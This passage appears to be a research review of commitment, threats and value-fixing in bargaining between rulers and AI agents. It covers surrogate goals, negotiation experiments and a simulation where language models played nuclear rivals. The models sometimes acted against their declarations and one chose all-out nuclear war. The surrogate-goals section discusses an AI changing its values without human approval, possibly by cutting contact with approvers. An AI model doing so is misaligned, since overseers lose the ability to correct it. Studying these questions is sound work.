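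Another approach keeps the original demands and changes only what happens after they clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this renegotiation. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One insists on half, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could add a clause to their programs so that, if their demands clash, each still tries to seize control but without any doomsday device. Or they could agree to simulate a war and honour the result.

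### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to a delegate so that threats target it instead of what the principal cares about. In the main example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Ann threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Ben's business unless he leaves the local market. An AI agent decides for Ben. If it refuses and Ann carries out her threat, she has wasted $100 and his business suffers.

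So Ben makes his agent care as much about Ann burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will give in as often as before. If it refuses and she burns the money, she is $100 poorer but Ben is unharmed.

Ann needs to trust that the agent has the new goal, and she also needs a reason to switch threats. The Center suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than the original one. This makes threatening the surrogate slightly better for Ann, which can make up for any doubt she has about the agent.

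A surrogate goal is itself a change of values for strategic reasons. The agent comes to care about burnt money only because of how Ann will respond, just as the paperclip maximiser made itself hate green paperclips. But this change is far narrower than fixing a ruler's values, because it gives the agent one new goal and leaves everyone's demands unchanged. Ben still cares only about his business, and he can use a different agent next time. If the agent reliably responds to the new threat as it would to the old one, he may not even have to change what it wants.

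Getting the agent to do this takes more than instructions. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* compares four methods on 101 scenarios. One explains the surrogate goal in the instructions, and another trains the model on examples. A third splits the task into three separate requests. The model first detects a threat against the surrogate goal, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to that version without seeing the original. The fourth uses the same three steps but adds training for the rewriting step. Training on examples and the three-step approach worked about equally well, and both did far better than instructions alone. The three-step approach also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

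The training used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so the results are better evidence of which methods are promising than of how reliable those methods would be now. The experiments also did not test whether a rival would trust the agent.

### What could stop the remedies from working

A safe Pareto improvement makes both sides better off if both adopt it, but each may hesitate to go first. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions each side would choose the same improvement on its own and would end up no worse off than if it had given in completely. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several of these assumptions as open problems.

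The proof assumes that each side commits without seeing what the other has done. The Center thinks the main argument also works when one side moves first, but has not fully checked this. The proof also requires each side to believe that rivals who reject the improvement will not bargain harder against those who accept it. Each side must also be able to verify what the other would have done in situations that never arise. For instance, Ben has to know that Ann would have demanded the same $80 if he had refused to take part. The Center hopes that surrogate goals can avoid this last requirement, since a rival might only have to check that the agent has the new goal.

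It is also not settled how to keep demands from rising. One standard, which the Center calls participation independence, requires an agent to demand the same whether or not its rival takes part. A stricter standard, foreknowledge independence, requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that its rival would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known that its rival would refuse. That agent meets the first standard but fails the second.

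If the stricter standard is necessary, timing matters. Suppose Ben sets his demands first, knowing that his agent will later have a surrogate goal. He can be reckless, because threats will no longer hurt him. If the agent already has the goal when it sets the demands, it has reason to be careful, because it has something to lose. A government that rushed to fix its demands might therefore be too late to use a surrogate goal.

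The Center expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but worries that people or early AI systems could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might strictly forbid its AI system to change its own values without human approval, as a precaution against the system turning on people. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, the surviving system could not get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

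The exception would be hard to write safely. A system that wanted to change its values for other reasons could try to describe the change as a surrogate goal, or cut off contact with the people meant to approve it. A developer could instead forbid the system to change its own values but let it build a delegate with a surrogate goal. A ruler who had fixed all his values could also use such a delegate, unless those values included a refusal to let anyone bargain on his behalf.

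## Evidence on whether negotiators who seem unable to yield gain by it

The bargaining models assume that people give way to someone who cannot back down. Experiments could test this, but no experimenter can yet fix a person's values. The closest evidence comes from negotiators who for other reasons seem unlikely to yield, such as those who are angry or hold an issue sacred.

### Conceding to an angry opponent

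*Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) describes three experiments on anger, based on work with Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead. Students at the University of Amsterdam played the seller of a batch of mobile phones and haggled by computer over the price, the warranty and the service contract. The buyer was really a program that made preset offers. Between rounds, the students read the buyer's notes on what it would offer next, believing that the buyer did not know they could see them. Some notes included a remark such as "this offer makes me really angry", some a happy remark, and some neither.

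In the first experiment, 128 students could earn up to 760 points. On average they demanded 490 from an angry buyer, 553 from a happy one and 540 from one whose feelings they did not know. They therefore demanded about 50 points less from an angry buyer than from one whose feelings were unknown, a difference of 7 per cent of the maximum. The students also became angrier when the buyer was angry, but they still gave up more.

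To find out why, the second experiment had 103 students guess, after negotiating, the worst terms the buyer would have accepted. When the buyer had conceded little, they thought an angry buyer would have held out for better terms than a happy one. Over six rounds they lowered their demands by 240 points for the angry buyer and 73 for the happy one. When the buyer had made large concessions, its mood made no significant difference. This fits Schelling's reasoning, since the students gave way partly because of where they thought the buyer would stop.

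The third experiment measured the average demands of 77 students who saw both the messages that the buyer knowingly sent them and the private notes.

| | Buyer sends happy messages | Buyer sends angry messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is privately happy** | 541 | 522 |
| **Buyer is privately angry** | 465 | 532 |

Students demanded 19 points less from a buyer who only pretended to be angry than from one who was happy throughout, and 76 points less from a buyer who was angry and hid it. Van Kleef thinks that angry messages frightened the students, who then paid less attention to what the buyer really felt. The students responded most to anger they believed they had discovered for themselves. An agent might likewise profit more from its values if a rival discovered them than if the agent announced them.

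These experiments measured how much negotiators demanded, not the deals they reached. Van Kleef stopped the negotiation after six rounds and left out the few students who had already agreed, so the results cannot show how often anger leads to an impasse. The stakes were also low, since points earned tickets in a lottery for about $40.

Showing anger wins concessions only from people who need the deal. In one experiment in *Get mad and get more than even* (Sinaceur and Tiedens, 2006), people read about an angry negotiator. In another, pairs negotiated face to face after one member of each pair was advised to show either anger or no emotion. In both experiments, people with poor alternatives conceded more to an angry negotiator, and in the face-to-face experiment they did so because they thought the angry negotiator was tougher. The same limit applies to Ann. If someone else has offered Ben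 $30, he will turn down her $20 however sure he is that she can't offer more.

People may also object to how someone shows that they will not yield. *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations* reports that anger won larger concessions from European Americans but smaller ones from Asian and Asian American negotiators. The difference seems to come from ideas about manners, because these Asian and Asian American negotiators also made larger concessions when the researchers presented anger as appropriate. According to Neuroscience News' *A Little Anger in Negotiations Pays*, researchers at Rice and Northwestern universities found that moderate anger won larger concessions than no anger, but that intense anger won smaller concessions than moderate anger because people thought it inappropriate.

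### Real and faked anger

Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested whether anger makes a threat more believable in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, 870 people each decided online how to split $1 with a stranger, who could refuse and leave them both with nothing. Before making an offer, they saw the stranger's written demand, for either 50 or 70 per cent, and a short film of her face. An angry face raised offers when the demand was 70 per cent but made no difference when it was 50.

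Angry faces raised offers when the demand was for more than half, but not when it was for half. If they simply frightened people, they should have raised offers in both cases. People often refuse less than half anyway, so a demand for half was already believable without an angry face. But the face also raised offers when participants were told it belonged to a typical player, not their own partner. It is harder to see why someone else's anger would make a partner's threat more credible.

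The stranger was an actress posing the expression, so the experiment shows that people respond to an angry face, but not whether such a face predicts refusal. *Predictably Angry* tested this separately. In that study, researchers photographed people before telling them about a similar game, then showed observers pairs of photographs, each with one person who had rejected a low offer and one who had accepted. They concluded that faces give a credible signal of who will reject. The people were not yet angry when photographed, so the cue may reflect something about their temperament, which is closer to a value than a passing mood is.

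Anger can hurt a negotiator's position once people suspect it is fake. In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), people demanded more from negotiators who faked anger because they trusted them less. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a negotiator. People demanded less when he drew on memories of something that had really angered him than when he was neutral. In another version he stayed calm and put on an angry face, and people demanded more.

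The man in the video had made himself angry on purpose about something unrelated to the deal, and his anger still worked. This suggests that a feeling someone produces deliberately can be convincing, as long as they really have it. That is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to adopt a value for strategic reasons. But the viewers did not know how he had produced his anger, and a rival who knew that a ruler had chosen to become vengeful might react differently.

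Anger may also lose negotiators more later than it gains them during the bargaining. *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, by Jang and Bottom, draws on a review of 142 earlier studies. In 85 per cent of them, one side was an accomplice of the researchers or a computer program. Only 6 per cent tied people's pay directly to the outcome of the bargaining, and only 20 per cent modelled any dealings after it.

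Jang and Bottom analysed 66 pairs of people who negotiated as buyer and seller over a software package, in an experiment with cash payments. They told some buyers to show anger and others to stay neutral, and paid them according to how well they convinced the seller. The buyers told to show anger did not earn significantly more points. The instruction had an estimated effect of 37 points, when a buyer could earn up to 11,500. Only two pairs failed to agree, and both had a buyer told to show anger.

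The seller then privately chose how much to invest in the software. Investing the maximum instead of the minimum cost the seller 3,500 points and raised the chance of a good product from 50 to 80 per cent. A good product was worth 20,000 points more to the buyer than a bad one, so the extra investment gained the buyer 6,000 points on average. Buyers' anger reduced the sellers' trust and led them to carry out the deal less well, and the angry buyers ended up with less.

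Many of the buyers were poor actors. Of the 37 who were supposed to seem angry, 11 were too unconvincing to the seller to earn any payment for it. The experiment is therefore a better test of feigned anger than of real anger. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four more studies in which feigned anger brought little benefit and did lasting harm, because it led to real anger and damaged trust on both sides.

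The damage matters most when a deal depends on later cooperation. Ann can take her $80 and never see Ben again, but a state that forced a treaty on its rival would have to worry about how well the rival kept it.

### Issues that people refuse to trade

Some people refuse a compromise because they think it would be wrong whatever they were offered in return. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied such refusals in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). They surveyed about 600 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. Each read a hypothetical peace deal that required their own side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some versions added a material benefit, such as money. In others, the opposing side also gave up something it held sacred.

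Among people who considered the issue sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while a sacrifice by the enemy reduced both. Someone who holds a sacred value is therefore harder to buy off than someone who has made Schelling's side bet, because an offer of money makes them more determined.

Ginges and colleagues measured reactions to proposed deals, not actual bargaining, so their results do not show that people with sacred values get better terms. Agreement with such people may also still be possible, because they objected less when a deal included a painful sacrifice by the other side. A rival who understood this could offer recognition or an apology instead of money.

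People may also call an issue sacred when it is not. *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel et al., 2009) reports an experiment in which both sides regarded an issue as sacred. When negotiators had good alternatives to a deal, strongly held sacred issues led to more impasses, worse joint results and lower opinions of the other side, but these effects were weaker when the alternatives were poor. Apparently some people who call an issue sacred will compromise on it if they lack a good alternative.

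A rival who knows this has a reason to test such claims by raising the penalty for refusal. If Ann really can't compromise, the test hurts them both, so a visibly fixed value would have an advantage over an ordinary sacred value.

Anger is less useful where values are at stake. Fieke Harinck and Gerben van Kleef reported in 2012 that anger helped in conflicts over interests but provoked retaliation in conflicts over values. *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* starts from a similar prediction, that people who face an angry opponent over a sacred issue will concede very little. If two rulers disagreed about religion rather than money, a show of resolve could make each of them firmer.

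### Helping without counting the cost

The evidence on promises is more favourable. In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016), Jillian Jordan and colleagues gave people a chance to help a stranger at a cost to themselves. Participants could find out the cost before deciding, or agree to help without looking. Another person then chose how much money to entrust to them.

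People who helped without looking received more trust, and justified it by returning more of the money. But people were also more likely to help without looking when the other person could see whether they had looked. Some of them presumably did so because they expected to benefit from seeming uncalculating. Even so, helping without looking remained a sign of trustworthiness, like the signs of honesty in Frank's model.

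Smiles are a weaker guarantee. Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which players talked before a prisoner's dilemma while a camera recorded their faces. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners were not reliably more likely to cooperate in return. Perhaps the partners doubted the smiles. Or they believed them and saw an opportunity to take advantage, which is a danger for anyone whose goodwill doesn't depend on how others behave. (Some other experiments did find that people cooperate more with partners who smile.)

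### Leaders thought to be mad

Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war. An aide recalled that Nixon called this the madman theory. In October 1969 he put American nuclear forces on a secret alert, hoping the Soviet Union would notice and press North Vietnam to settle. The war went on for years without a settlement.

The political scientist Roseanne McManus tested the theory on many leaders in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021). She found that a reputation for madness makes other states more likely to challenge a leader. Once a crisis has begun, the reputation is sometimes harmful too, although it may help under certain conditions.

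In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), McManus distinguishes leaders who seem unable to weigh consequences from leaders who weigh them but have extreme preferences. She also separates madness about a particular issue from madness in general. Using the cases of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi, she argues that extreme preferences about a single issue help a leader most.

In 1938 Britain and France believed that Hitler would go to war over the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, but hoped he would stop once he had it. If they had thought him generally mad, a concession would have seemed useless, because, as Myerson points out, a threat needs a believable promise to go with it. The difference between these two beliefs about Hitler resembles the difference between adding one value and changing all of them. Britain and France conceded the territory but were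 wrong about the promise. Hitler occupied Prague less than six months later, and Britain then guaranteed Poland's independence.

Four cases are too few to settle the question, and the effects of a leader's reputation among other states are hard to separate from those of his army, his allies and his past behaviour. Leaders with a reputation for madness may also get into more dangerous disputes than others, which would make the reputation look more harmful than it is.

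Threats backed by automated systems may be more convincing than threats from leaders who seem mad. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites 2025 experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz on how people judge automated nuclear threats. That work suggests such threats may be more credible because people have less control over carrying them out. This supports the case for using delegates rather than for changing a ruler's values.

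### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne also ran a simulation called Project Kahn, in which three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides declared what they intended to do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the declaration. Some of the crises had a deadline.

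| | Declaration matched action | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | over 70% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | over 70% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.)

Gemini came closest to Nixon's theory. It described its unpredictability as a deliberate strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war on purpose. It also won the fewest games. But Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so part of the style came from the role. GPT-5.2 also played that leader in some games, but never called unpredictability a strategy.

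Threats rarely worked for any of the models. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, and after 18 per cent of the moves that used nuclear weapons. The few threats that succeeded came from models that had already shown they would follow through. Ann would do badly against opponents like these, because they gave way far less often than she needs Ben to.

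No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor gesture to complete surrender, in any game. The closest they came was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. Committing to stand firm gains a negotiator nothing from a rival that never yields, even if the rival sees the commitment clearly.

An agent can also be credible in a way that hurts it, as GPT-5.2 was when it played without deadlines. Its rivals rated its resolve "highly credible" more often than anyone else's, but they had learned to expect restraint, so they escalated because they thought it safe. Payne recalls a similar result from a 2025 tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which earlier OpenAI models kept cooperating even among hostile opponents and did disastrously. A ruler who visibly fixed a commitment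 to peace, without also fixing a willingness to defend himself, could likewise lead rivals to think it safe to escalate.

Payne also argues that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. When Claude played against itself, both sides were highly credible, nuclear weapons were used by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. But when GPT-5.2 played against itself, both sides were just as credible and the game lasted 40 turns. Each model played itself only once, so the difference could come from the models or the scenarios.

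Panda and Reddie (2026) observe in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that experiments like these have produced alarming headlines. King's College London announced in *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. In Payne's paper, the 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing. The simulation is useful for seeing how these models handle threats and reputations, but it is a poor guide to what a government would do, since no one dies when a model refuses to back down. More capable models have also appeared since.

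### Reputations that can change

In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, often doing less than it had declared. On the next turn, Gemini noted this pattern and used it to predict a conventional attack. But the deadline was near, and GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which one of the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war.

A language model's weights normally stay the same during play, so GPT-5.2 had not acquired new values by the last turn. It faced a new situation. A rival may therefore be unable to predict even an agent with fixed values, unless the rival knows what those values imply when the stakes are highest.

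None of the people in the other studies had fixed their own values. The angry buyer in van Kleef's experiments kept making concessions in every round. The negotiators who faked anger in Jang and Bottom's study could drop it once the deal was done, and Nixon could stop acting like a madman. Their opponents had to judge their feelings or character, but never whether they had made themselves unable to change.

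Values that a rival can see are permanent could work better than these displays, because the rival could not hope to wait them out. They could also work worse, because their owner could no longer correct a misjudgement. Even Chlaß and Miettinen's players, who could actually bind themselves, did so for only a single deal.

AI systems would allow a closer test, because researchers could train a model to refuse low offers, keep its weights fixed, and let its opponents examine it before they bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans a related test of whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering better alternatives. The test would start with conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to others, and finally to simulations such as Project Kahn.

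## Whether rulers with AI would fix all their values, and for what reason

Negotiators in the experiments tried to look firm about a price or a single issue. A ruler with a strong ability to modify himself could make all his values permanent, including those that have nothing to do with his rivals. Whether he would do so depends on how much he could gain and whether gain is his motive.

### Conviction and strategy

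MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes people who fix what they believe or want. The religious zealot acts from conviction and would want the change even if nobody else ever learned of it. The political extremist acts strategically, to prove his loyalty to his party, so the party has to be able to see it. People under social pressure could have either motive. Some already feel the abhorrence their community expects and would be glad to keep it, while others only want to avoid suspicion.

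*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, lists commitment technology and preference-shaping technology separately. Under commitment technology, it describes countries that use AI to bind themselves to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation hurts them too. Under preference-shaping technology, it describes a believer who makes it much harder to change his own mind, never undoes this, and perhaps alters his children's beliefs as well. The countries have a strategic reason, but they bind only their actions. A ruler could also fix his own values for strategic reasons, but that isn't among the examples.

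MacAskill also mentions people who fear what might replace their values. A democrat would not want to risk a future fascist takeover, and a fascist would not want his regime to fall to liberal democracy, so leaving the future open could seem reckless to both. Although rivals cause this fear, someone who fixes his values because of it is protecting what he believes in rather than trying to get better terms from them, so his motive is closer to conviction.

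People can come to sincerely hold a value they first adopted for strategic reasons. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure. The Church escaped that pressure because it was able to change its position. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

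### One disposition or all of them

Most of the bargaining theory supports adopting one narrow disposition. Miller and colleagues expect an AI system to change its utility function in order to bargain, promise, threaten or resist blackmail, all of which concern how it treats other agents. Similarly, Ben's offer depends only on whether Ann will refuse less than $80. He would not offer more if she also fixed her taste in music and her views on the afterlife.

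Ann would also have more to regret if she fixed all her values. Suppose she has 20 wants, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of turning out to be a mistake. If she fixes one, she has a 5 per cent chance of being stuck with a mistake, but if she fixes all 20, she has a 64 per cent chance of being stuck with at least one.

Changing one value can fail as a commitment if the person's other values can still change. Ann made herself lose 81 units of utility from accepting any share under $80, when each dollar was worth one unit to her. If she later needs money badly and a dollar becomes worth two units, a $50 share is worth 100 minus 81, or 19, and she accepts it. To prevent this, she has to fix how the new value ranks against her others. She could make accepting any share under $80 worse than getting nothing, however much she wants the money. This is still a single disposition, and she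 can still change her mind about everything else.

Some values sound narrow but can affect any decision. One of MacAskill's examples is a person who wants to obey a favourite religious teacher and wants to keep wanting this. He has fixed only one preference, but the teacher can now tell him what to do about marriage, money or war. Someone fixing his values for strategic reasons would have little use for this preference unless his rivals trusted the teacher.

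### When it helps to fix the values one already has

A ruler can gain by fixing values he already holds if a rival expects to outlast or persuade him. Persuasion could become much more dangerous with advanced AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that some ideas might be so potent that anyone who merely considers them will probably adopt them, and that they might also discourage any further change of mind. A ruler whose rival could produce such ideas would have good reason to make his most important values immune to them.

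*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, compares fixing one's own values to Odysseus having himself bound before he sailed past the Sirens, because he knew their song would capture him. An agent should normally stay open to revising its values. But if its future self will predictably fall under someone else's influence, refusing that self's request to revise them protects the agent's freedom.

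A ruler who fixes his values to protect himself from persuasion does not have to prove to his rival that he has done so, just as the ropes would have held Odysseus whether or not the Sirens knew about them. He therefore avoids the problem of verification that makes other uses of fixed values difficult. But he also shuts out good arguments. Odysseus knew where the Sirens were and when he had passed them, whereas a ruler might be unable to tell a persuasive falsehood from a truth he ought to hear.

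A ruler may also need to fix his existing values to make a promise that outlasts him. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI. A rival that feared for its survival might attack before then. The United States could promise never to use its lead to threaten another country's existence, but the rival could doubt this even if it trusted the present government, because new people will come to power, and people who now want only security may want more once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, because standard models of signalling assume that a state's "type", here how much it would want to exploit its lead, stays the same.

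The rival's doubt can grow quickly as governments change. Suppose the rival thinks that each new government has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to exploit the lead. Over five changes of government, the chance that at least one would be willing is 41 per cent. If the present government could fix its own restraint and pass it on to every successor, this risk would disappear.

Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state would pay at least as much as a restrained one to avoid an attack, since it expects to profit more from its lead later. A rival therefore learns little from seeing a state spend money to look peaceful. The rival would learn much more from seeing the state permanently give up the wish to dominate, because an aggressive state would then lose the later gains it was waiting for.

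But a democracy can't fix the values of leaders it has not yet elected. Patell and Guest look instead at the AI systems those leaders would rely on. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. In the most ambitious version, each system would also refuse to help build a successor that lacked this restraint. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, let alone over many generations, and rivals would also need to be sure that no secret system existed. Even if the plan worked, it would fix only the values of the AI systems acting for the United States, and the country's leaders could still change their minds.

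### What permanence costs

Someone who permanently fixes a value, even a narrow one, can't correct it if it turns out to be wrong. The two AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* fixed only a policy of punishing bullies, and this caused a disaster. If they had left the policy open, they might have talked it over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could enforce an agreement indefinitely even if both sides regretted it. Patell and Guest add that the ability to change an AI system's goals is often considered necessary for preventing accidents, and that anyone who learned to fix good principles could use the same method to fix malicious ones.

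A ruler's values may also be far from the ones he would hold after thinking them through. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres in different directions are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people have so far walked only the ten metres. With help from advanced AI, a ruler could take his reflection much further, unless he had already fixed his values.

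Not everyone would see this as a loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would doubt that reflection could change their minds, dismiss the idea as confused, or regard their more reflective selves as alien and undesirable. Someone with that attitude has a reason to fix his values out of conviction and will think he gives up little by doing so, whereas someone who is unsure of his values gives up much more. The people most willing to fix their values are therefore probably those who need the least strategic reason to do it.

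Fixing one's values can also backfire when rivals change. Suppose Ann commits to refusing less than $80 of any $100 and gains $30 from Ben, who has no other offer. Her next five partners would each have agreed to an equal split, but they can get $30 elsewhere and won't accept $20, so she loses $50 each time. Over the six deals she is $220 worse off than if she had stayed flexible. A later rival may also find a threat she never thought of, and if she has fixed everything she wants, she can't adopt a new disposition to deal with it.

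Fixing one's values can also prevent compromise, depending on which values are fixed. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that groups with very different values could often gain a great deal by trading with each other. One group might turn the Milky Way into an ordinary kind of utopia while another used every other reachable galaxy to create as much wellbeing as possible, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. They could make this trade even if both had fixed their values long before, but not if one had permanently committed itself to letting no one, anywhere, live by different values.

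A value that someone adopts to win concessions is usually a refusal of some kind, so it is more likely than most sincere convictions to hinder compromise. Sincere convictions about how other people must live are the exception, and a zealot may well hold some.

### Commitments that expire

A commitment often needs to last only until the rival would rather settle than wait. Suppose Ann and Ben are negotiating a $100 deal that loses 3 per cent of its value each week. Ann refuses to take less than $80, and Ben knows the date on which her refusal will end. He can accept $20 now, or wait until then and take half of what is left. Half the remaining value is $20.05 after 30 weeks and $19.45 after 31. A refusal that lasts 31 weeks therefore gives Ben the same reason to settle as one that lasts forever. If the deal lost 3 per cent a year, Ann would need 31 years. If she has misjudged Ben and he refuses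 anyway, she can try again when the time is up.

Promises can have time limits as well. Patell and Guest note that a rival may expect an American lead in AI to be temporary, in which case it needs reassurance only until the situation changes. If the rival in the earlier example expects to catch up after two changes of government, it faces a 19 per cent risk of an aggressive government instead of 41 per cent. American restraint would have to last for only those two. (An expiry date can also set off a race to be stronger when it arrives, as with the agreement between the United States and China.)

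A ruler might also include an escape clause. Forethought suggests that the parties to an early agreement about the future could let a later AI model cancel it if the model judged that they had reasoned badly, given what they could have known at the time. The model would have to ignore regret that came only from how things turned out. If Kavka's leader had threatened retaliation for good reasons and her rival attacked anyway, she would regret the threat, but the clause would not release her, so her rival would still have to fear her. Forethought also considers a cap on the resources that anyone can commit in advance, say 10 per cent of what they will eventually have. Under such a cap, a mistake in a ruler's fixed values would do less damage, but he would also have less to put behind a threat.

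Temporary arrangements don't always stay temporary. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, would cover 10,230 years. With a 90 per cent chance of getting through each period, the leaders would have a 35 per cent chance of getting through all ten. If every period lasted only 10 years, they would need to get through 1,023 of them to cover the same time, and at the same odds they would have practically no chance.

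A value could renew itself in a similar way. If a ruler adopts a desire for revenge that is set to last 20 years, and that desire includes a wish to keep it, he will spend those years looking for a way to cancel the expiry date. He could leave that wish out, but then he might drop the desire too early. It would be safer to give someone else control over when the desire ends, though that person would have to end it on the right day and not before.

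### Threats against people with scruples

MacAskill thinks technology might one day make territory, especially distant star systems, much easier to defend than to attack, so that several powers could hold what they had indefinitely. Even then, one power could threaten to do something on its own territory that another would find unbearable.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he thinks are worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

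Suppose Bob has 100 units of resources and would give up as many as 30 to prevent the cruelty. If Alice demands 20, he hands them over. If she keeps making new threats and he judges each one separately, he has 20 units left after four threats in total, even though Alice has not harmed any animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about people who hold the correct moral view, whatever that is. Such people may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

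Threats that people do carry out could be even worse. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things. If an hour of torture outweighs 20 hours of happiness, and people use 5 per cent of all resources for torture and the rest for happiness, the bad outweighs the good by 100 to 95. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into the problem deeply and that little has been published about it, partly because describing threats can make them more likely. They doubt that all sides would agree to laws that reliably prevented threats, or that such laws would last.

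Bob therefore has a strong strategic reason to change himself, but the obvious change, visibly making his concern for animals permanent, would harm him because Alice would know that he could never learn to ignore her threats. He needs a separate refusal to give in to extortion, based on a sound definition of extortion and strong enough to hold while animals suffered. Someone who thinks that cruelty outweighs almost everything else may be unable to accept the risk of that suffering, and might do better with a surrogate goal.

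### When nobody is left to bargain with

A ruler who controlled the whole world would have no rivals, so fixing his values would give him no bargaining advantage. He could still want to do it out of conviction, and fewer people could talk him out of it. MacAskill thinks a global dictator would be less likely to reflect on his values, because moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator would never have to listen to an opposing view.

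Rulers sometimes have strategic reasons to bind themselves even without a rival. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that some rulers have limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest more, and argues that an all-powerful AI system might do the same. Suppose people produce 40 units when they expect the ruler to take everything, and 100 when he can take no more than half. He gets 50 if he binds himself and 40 if he doesn't. But he only has to limit what he takes, which he can do without fixing all his values, and if machines did all the work he would have little reason to do even that.

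*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that the terms of a commitment depend on who has power when the two sides agree to it. People who want a commitment from an AI system that may become more capable than they are should therefore seek it while they still have leverage over the system. Likewise, a ruler who is falling behind should ask the ruler who is ahead to fix his restraint now, because that ruler will have no reason to agree once his rival can no longer hurt him.

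A ruler may also later be clever enough to defeat whatever enforces the commitment. This is one reason to change values rather than bind actions, since a ruler who no longer wants to escape a promise will not look for a way out.

A value can also outlast the reason for adopting it. If a ruler permanently fixes a hatred of compromise only to get better terms, and then defeats his last rival, the whole world will have to live with that hatred. A commitment that expires would avoid this, unless the ruler had arranged to keep renewing it.

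The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values would last so long. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can survive more or less indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software also decays, though it doesn't age as people do. Immortality alone wouldn't let anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could go on competing. Hanson estimates that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

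Hanson's examples are weaker evidence against people who fix their values on purpose, because no city or nation has had the means to do that. But he also doubts that an AI system's values would form a separate part that stays the same while everything else in it changes. If he is right, Ann has a problem as well as the zealot, because she needs to add one want without changing the rest of her mind.

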